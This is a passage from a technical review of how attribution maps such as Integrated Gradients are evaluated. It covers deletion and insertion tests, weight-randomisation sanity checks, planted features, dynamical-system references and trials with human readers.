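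The choice of fill matters for the results above. Filling with the average training image would favour Expected Gradients, which on a linear model gives the same attributions as IG starting from that image. A mean fill would also help IG starting from the average colour, which did well on ResNet-50. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) starts its insertion test from a blurred image to stay closer to real photographs. This should favour methods that also start from a blurred image.

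### Unfamiliar images

When a network gives a low class score to a photograph with some pixels covered, deletion and insertion experiments cannot show whether it lost evidence for the class or reacted to an image unlike any it was trained on.

*Back to the Baseline* measured how unfamiliar the images are to the network by their distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal features. Insertion starts from pure fill, and 80% of its score accrued while the images were still far from the training data. For deletion, 80% accrued while the images were still close to it. Rankings by insertion were much more stable across 11 fills than rankings by deletion. The paper's explanation is that insertion favours whichever map brings the image close to the training data in the fewest steps, which depends little on the fill, so the stability may not count in insertion's favour.

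None of the existing fills in the study solved the problem, because those that removed more information also produced less familiar images. Filling the gap with a generated continuation of the scene did not avoid this trade-off. The researchers report that their own fill, an image generated for the particular network, improves on it. With most of the existing fills, the network confidently predicted some class even when the whole image was fill, so the end of a deletion curve does not represent the absence of evidence that the test assumes.

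Any such test should at least distinguish a real map from a random one. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that one published test, which checks whether deleting relevant pixels lowers the score, does not, and suggests that unfamiliar images may be the cause. In Yang and colleagues' results for VGG-16, IG's deletion score of 0.222 is barely better than the random order's 0.227, although its insertion score is nearly twice as high as the random one.

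### Vision transformers

All the networks in these tables are convolutional and date from 2016 or earlier. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and combines information across them. IG needs only the gradient with respect to the input, so it runs on a vision transformer unchanged. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) benchmarks 13 methods, including IG, on both kinds of network, and notes that newer transformer designs break the structural assumptions that families of attribution methods rely on.

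*DAVE* (2026) compares its transformer method with IG and others on networks such as ViT-B and DeiT-B, and reports the flattest deletion curves for its own method. It treats a flat curve and a large area under it as good, the reverse of the usual deletion score. This makes sense if the least important pixels are deleted first, since the network's score should then stay high for longer. A reader who compares deletion scores from two papers first has to check whether higher or lower is better in each.

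*Back to the Baseline* found that the fill makes the ranking by deletion as unstable on a vision transformer as on ResNet50. A transformer takes an image as patches, so one can leave a whole patch out of the input instead of filling it. But a path method gives a number for every pixel, and deleting a single pixel still requires a fill.

### Methods built to score well

A score is weaker evidence when a method was designed to maximise it. *Learn to Rank* trains a network to produce attribution maps using a smooth version of the deletion and insertion scores as its objective. Good results on those scores show that the training worked, but they are not independent evidence that the maps are good explanations.

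*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows that maps optimised only for their effect on the network's output could induce the target class from an all-black input in 97.1% of cases for ResNet50 and 99.5% for DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. A black image contains no evidence for any object, so the maps must have supplied the pattern the network responded to. Adding a constraint on the network's internal activity reduced the rate to 0.1% for both networks.

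The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect attribution map that outperforms leading methods on existing metrics. The review also finds that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank the same methods differently. These rankings are of class activation maps, which locate evidence using a network's internal feature maps rather than a path, but metrics disagree in the same way about SAMP, which does worse on ROAD than on DiffID.

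## Experiments with scrambled models, planted features and human readers

Deletion and insertion tests alter the photograph, whereas a randomization test keeps the photograph and replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. If an attribution map explains what the network has learned, it should change after this replacement. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to several attribution methods, including IG.

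### Scrambling the weights

The researchers used Inception-v3 for ImageNet photographs and smaller networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They replaced the weights layer by layer from the output down to the input, in 17 stages for Inception-v3. After each stage they made a new map and compared it with the original. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it with both signed and absolute attributions.

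The plain gradient's map changed as it should, but guided backpropagation's map stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Its maps for a trained network and a fully random one were virtually indistinguishable on an X-ray from a task where networks estimate a child's age from the bones.

For IG, the correlation between signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the map for a photograph of a junco still showed a recognisable bird after several stages of randomisation.

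In a companion experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Many of IG's attributions changed sign compared with a normally trained network, but the digit was still clearly visible in the map. They concluded that an analyst who relied on visual inspection could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

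### Why the photograph shows through

With a black baseline, IG multiplies each pixel's brightness by an average gradient. Random weights make the gradient random but leave the brightness unchanged. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 1 and another 0.1, and the size of each average gradient is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The brighter pixel then gets the larger attribution, in absolute value, 95% of the time, so two unrelated networks would rank the pixels in the same order about 90% of the time. A map of magnitudes therefore looks like a grainy copy of the photograph, or a grainy negative if the baseline is white, whatever the network computes.

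Adebayo and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying images by random vectors, and found that the structure of the image dominated the product, especially for images with many zeros. They also worked out the case of a linear model with random weights, where the gradient looks like white noise and IG looks like a noisy version of the input. Their formula for IG in this case has a stray factor of 1/2, since completeness requires the attributions of $w \cdot x$ to sum to $w \cdot (x - x')$. The error doesn't affect the argument, because halving every attribution doesn't change how the map looks.

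The architecture itself can add structure to the gradient. In a network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In an evenly coloured area they are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The gradient can therefore trace outlines even when the filter is random, much as an edge detector does without any training.

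### The dispute over signs and black pixels

This work first appeared as a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. In it, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded in *A Note about*, which deals only with IG on MNIST. They argued that the similarity arose because the analysis took absolute values and included pixels that get zero attribution from every network.

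About 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline they have zero attribution in both maps. After taking absolute values, these shared zeros occupy the lowest ranks in both. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image is

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

This gives a correlation of 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$, although the maps share only their zeros. In a simulation, Sundararajan and Taly also found a correlation above 0.8 with half the pixels at zero. When the attributions keep their signs, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and no longer raise the correlation.

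They then compared trained and randomized networks on 50 MNIST images:

| Comparison | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, without black pixels | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from the brightness factor. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same kind of image by two random vectors and compared the products, they got an average correlation of 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.413 to 0.437.

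They also drew the maps with positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels. In these maps, parts of a figure 8 switched from positive to negative as the weights became random. The trained network's attributions covered whole strokes, while those of the random networks were broken up. The sum of the attributions also fell towards zero, as completeness requires when the network no longer gives the digit a high score. A display that scales every map to its own maximum hides this drop.

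Sundararajan and Taly's reply shows that IG's attributions depend on the weights, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the maps are trustworthy. The bird maps probably look similar because of the brightness factor and the edges. Shared zeros can't explain the similarity, because a photograph of a bird has far fewer purely black pixels than an MNIST digit. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports both signed and unsigned correlations, and the two teams largely agree on the numbers. Their disagreement matters to anyone who displays IG as a map of magnitudes, because that display discards most of the information that separates a trained network from a random one.

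### Limits of the randomization test

A map can pass the test without being informative. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent score. Their argument concerns SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that includes the covariance between corresponding patches of two maps. If the map for each network is fresh noise, the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is very low, which counts as a good result. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the scrambled weights from the noisiness of the method. It also ranked methods very differently from an experiment that covered parts of photographs with blurred copies, in which guided backpropagation did substantially better than IG.

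The dummy axiom gives another reason not to demand that maps change completely. The network can be written as $g(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ stands for the lower layers and $g$ for the upper ones. If $\varphi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the network, and dummy requires an attribution of zero for that pixel even after $g$ is randomized. If $\varphi$ doesn't depend on half the pixels, the formula above gives a rank correlation of about 0.86 between the absolute values of the maps for two unrelated choices of $g$. A method could get a lower correlation only by giving nonzero attributions to pixels that don't affect the output.

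Binder and colleagues observed this with VGG-16 when they kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomized the rest. In their LRP maps, areas such as grass and the surface of a lake had little relevance both before and after. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomizing a layer may also have little effect on the output. With ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits before and after randomizing a layer were clearly correlated. If the new weights happened to compute exactly the same function, implementation invariance would require the same map.

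The test is still in use. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes versions that randomize the whole network, individual layers, or successive layers starting from either end. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass it and still be useless for the task at hand.

Newer results show that the choice of measure still matters. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a vision transformer with built-in explanation maps. After full randomization, IG changed more than the other methods, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the old and new maps. The built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963, even though only 10.9% of the patches in its top tenth stayed there, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity can be high even for unrelated maps if both spread their credit widely and have no negative values. It is about 0.75 for such maps when their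 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The measures in the 2018 study did not have this problem, as all were close to zero when Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of 50 photographs with random noise.

*GeoXplain* (2026) reports a test that scrambled Aurora, a large weather model, from the output back to the input. Every method's maps lost almost all their strength once the first layers were also random, which is consistent with the falling totals in the MNIST experiment.

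*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both the maps and the routes by which credit travels from the output back to the pixels. The distributions of routes differed sharply as soon as the first layer was randomized, while some maps kept part of their structure even after full randomization. For one version of LRP on VGG-16, the rank correlation was still 0.341. For individual images, the similarity of the maps barely predicted the similarity of the routes. IG has no counterpart to this measure, because it uses only the function $F$. A comparison of routes would show a difference even if someone only reordered the hidden neurons, a change that implementation invariance requires an attribution to ignore. Whether this sensitivity is an advantage depends on whether the user wants to explain the function or the calculation behind it.

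### Planting the answer

Randomization can show that a map depends on the weights, but not that it highlights the right pixels. To test that, researchers need to know which pixels are right, and one way is to plant the decisive feature themselves. They can sort photographs into two classes at random, paste a small mark into every image of one class, and train a network to tell the classes apart. If the network classifies new images correctly, it must be using the mark. A map could then be scored by the share of its attribution that falls on the mark.

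The choice of baseline can determine a path method's result regardless of what the network learns. If the mark and the baseline are both black, every monotone path assigns the mark zero attribution. If the baseline is the same photograph without the mark, only the marked pixels change along a monotone path, so the mark receives all the attribution. A perfect score in the second case follows from completeness and is no evidence that the method works well.

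Less than a perfect score need not be an error either. Let $s$ be the brightness of the mark and $b$ that of its surroundings, and suppose the network has learned to respond to a bright mark on a dark background:

$$F(s, b) = s(1 - b).$$

For a white mark on mid-grey, the input is $(1, 1/2)$ and the score is 1/2. IG with a black baseline gives 0.75 to the mark and −0.25 to the surroundings. The mark gets only 75% of the total absolute attribution, although the network only detects the mark. The negative share is correct for this baseline, since brightening the surroundings lowers the score.

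The dummy axiom is the most relevant to this design. It implies that if the exact IG attribution of a pixel outside the mark is not zero, the network responds to that pixel somewhere along the path. The network then uses something besides the mark, at least for the darkened images between the baseline and the photograph, even if the experimenter believed that only the mark mattered.

Object outlines are a weaker substitute for planted marks, because a network may rely on the background. *Playing the Network Backward* measures how much of the attribution lies inside hand-drawn outlines in 565 ImageNet photographs. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the plain gradient scored 0.411 and the paper's best method scored 0.711. In a separate comparison, changing one setting of that method, which controls how widely it spreads credit, lowered the score from 0.723 to 0.461. The network was the same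 throughout, so a higher score may only mean that the map is more concentrated. The paper warns that a sharper map can leave out evidence outside the object that the network uses.

### Functions with known contributions

Researchers can also choose the function that the network has to learn, instead of planting a feature. Higgs and colleagues describe a benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues in which the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so every input's contribution is known. As with $x_1 + 4\min(x_2, 1)$, the axioms then determine the attributions, whichever path is used. The benchmark can therefore test whether the network has learned the function, but not whether the straight line is better than another path.

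Higgs and colleagues used a system in which the inputs interact. The Lorenz-63 equations describe a simplified fluid with three quantities, and small differences in the starting state can grow into large ones. The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state a short time ahead, and its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They built the reference for IG in three steps:

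1. Compute from the equations how each predicted quantity responds to a small change in each starting quantity.
2. Put these derivatives into the IG formula in place of the network's gradient, with the average state as the baseline.
3. Compare the result with IG on the network, for 500 states of the system.

They built a second reference in the same way for methods with a built-in baseline, such as gradient times input. The study reports the following ranges for the two groups of attribution methods, though the correlations between sizes leave out one version of LRP.

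| Agreement | With the group's own reference | With the other group's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign | 90–100% | 65–76% |
| Correlation between sizes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The signs mostly agree even with the wrong reference, because the equations largely fix the direction of each effect. Effect sizes depend much more on the baseline and the formula.

If the method agrees closely with its own reference, this shows that the network learned derivatives close to the true ones. This agreement cannot validate the straight line or the baseline, because the reference uses both. A reference built from the Shapley value would divide interaction effects differently, just as the two methods divide $x_1x_2^2$ differently.

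The most useful finding for users of attribution is that a network can forecast well and still have inaccurate attributions. For six of the seven methods, the attributions tended to be furthest from their reference when the system was calm, which was also when the forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly in calm periods, so a network can forecast well with the wrong derivatives. When the system was unstable, the forecasts were worse but the attributions were closer to the reference. Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so an accurate network's attributions can add up to the right total and still be wrong for individual inputs. The same could happen in an image classifier.

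### Maps in front of readers

No similarity score measures whether a map helps a retina specialist grade a photograph. Adebayo and colleagues judged, without testing readers, that a map from a badly trained network could mislead an analyst. Sundararajan and Taly, who also did not test readers, wrote that more work was needed to understand how viewers interpret the difference between maps from trained and random networks.

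A trial of maps has to separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the network's prediction. Suppose doctors grade 70 of 100 photographs correctly on their own, 80 when they see the network's grade, and 80 when they see the grade and a map. Comparing only the doctors' results on their own with their results using both would credit the map with an improvement that came entirely from the grade.

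Overall accuracy can also hide a change in how much readers trust the network. Suppose the network is right about 90 photographs and wrong about 10:

| What readers see | Correct when the network is right | Correct when the network is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90 |
| Grade and map | 89 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 90 |

The total is the same, but readers with the map have become worse at noticing the network's mistakes. This effect is plausible because a map can look convincing when the prediction is wrong. In one *qZACH-ViT* example, a new training method made the map smoother, but the network misclassified the image. Adebayo and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias when highlighted edges happen to coincide with the object. A good control would therefore be a map from a network with random weights. If readers did equally well with it, the benefit would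 come from outlining the object rather than explaining the network.

The axioms don't predict the outcome of a trial with human readers, because they constrain only the attribution values, not how people interpret them. Completeness might help readers who see the signed totals for each region, but not those who see only a map scaled to its own maximum. The impossibility theorems also apply if readers must predict how the network will respond to a small change in the image, although readers could still succeed by using what they know about photographs.

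IG maps might also be useful for debugging. *GNN-VIEW* presents a tool that shows them to developers of weather and ocean models. The paper examines a forecast for Hurricane Laura in 2020, shortly after landfall, in which the model got a temperature right and the rainfall badly wrong. For the temperature, most of the attribution went to the same variable six hours earlier, close to the same location. For the rainfall, the leading inputs were temperature and pressure patterns at higher altitudes. Moisture and wind, which are known to drive rainfall, ranked low or not at all, and earlier rainfall was not among the top ten inputs.

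The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate rain with large-scale weather patterns instead of its direct causes. They present this as a hypothesis for developers to test, and leave user studies to future work. The case shows how developers can use a map to decide what to investigate, but not whether they find faults faster with the tool.

Readers also need to know the baseline to tell what an attribution map explains. Higgs and colleagues describe a study in which Mamalakis and colleagues explained a network that calculates the average global temperature from a map of local temperatures. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the attributions covered much of the tropics and subtropics. With the average for 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, land and mid-latitude oceans stood out, because the attributions now explained why 2022 was warmer than that period.
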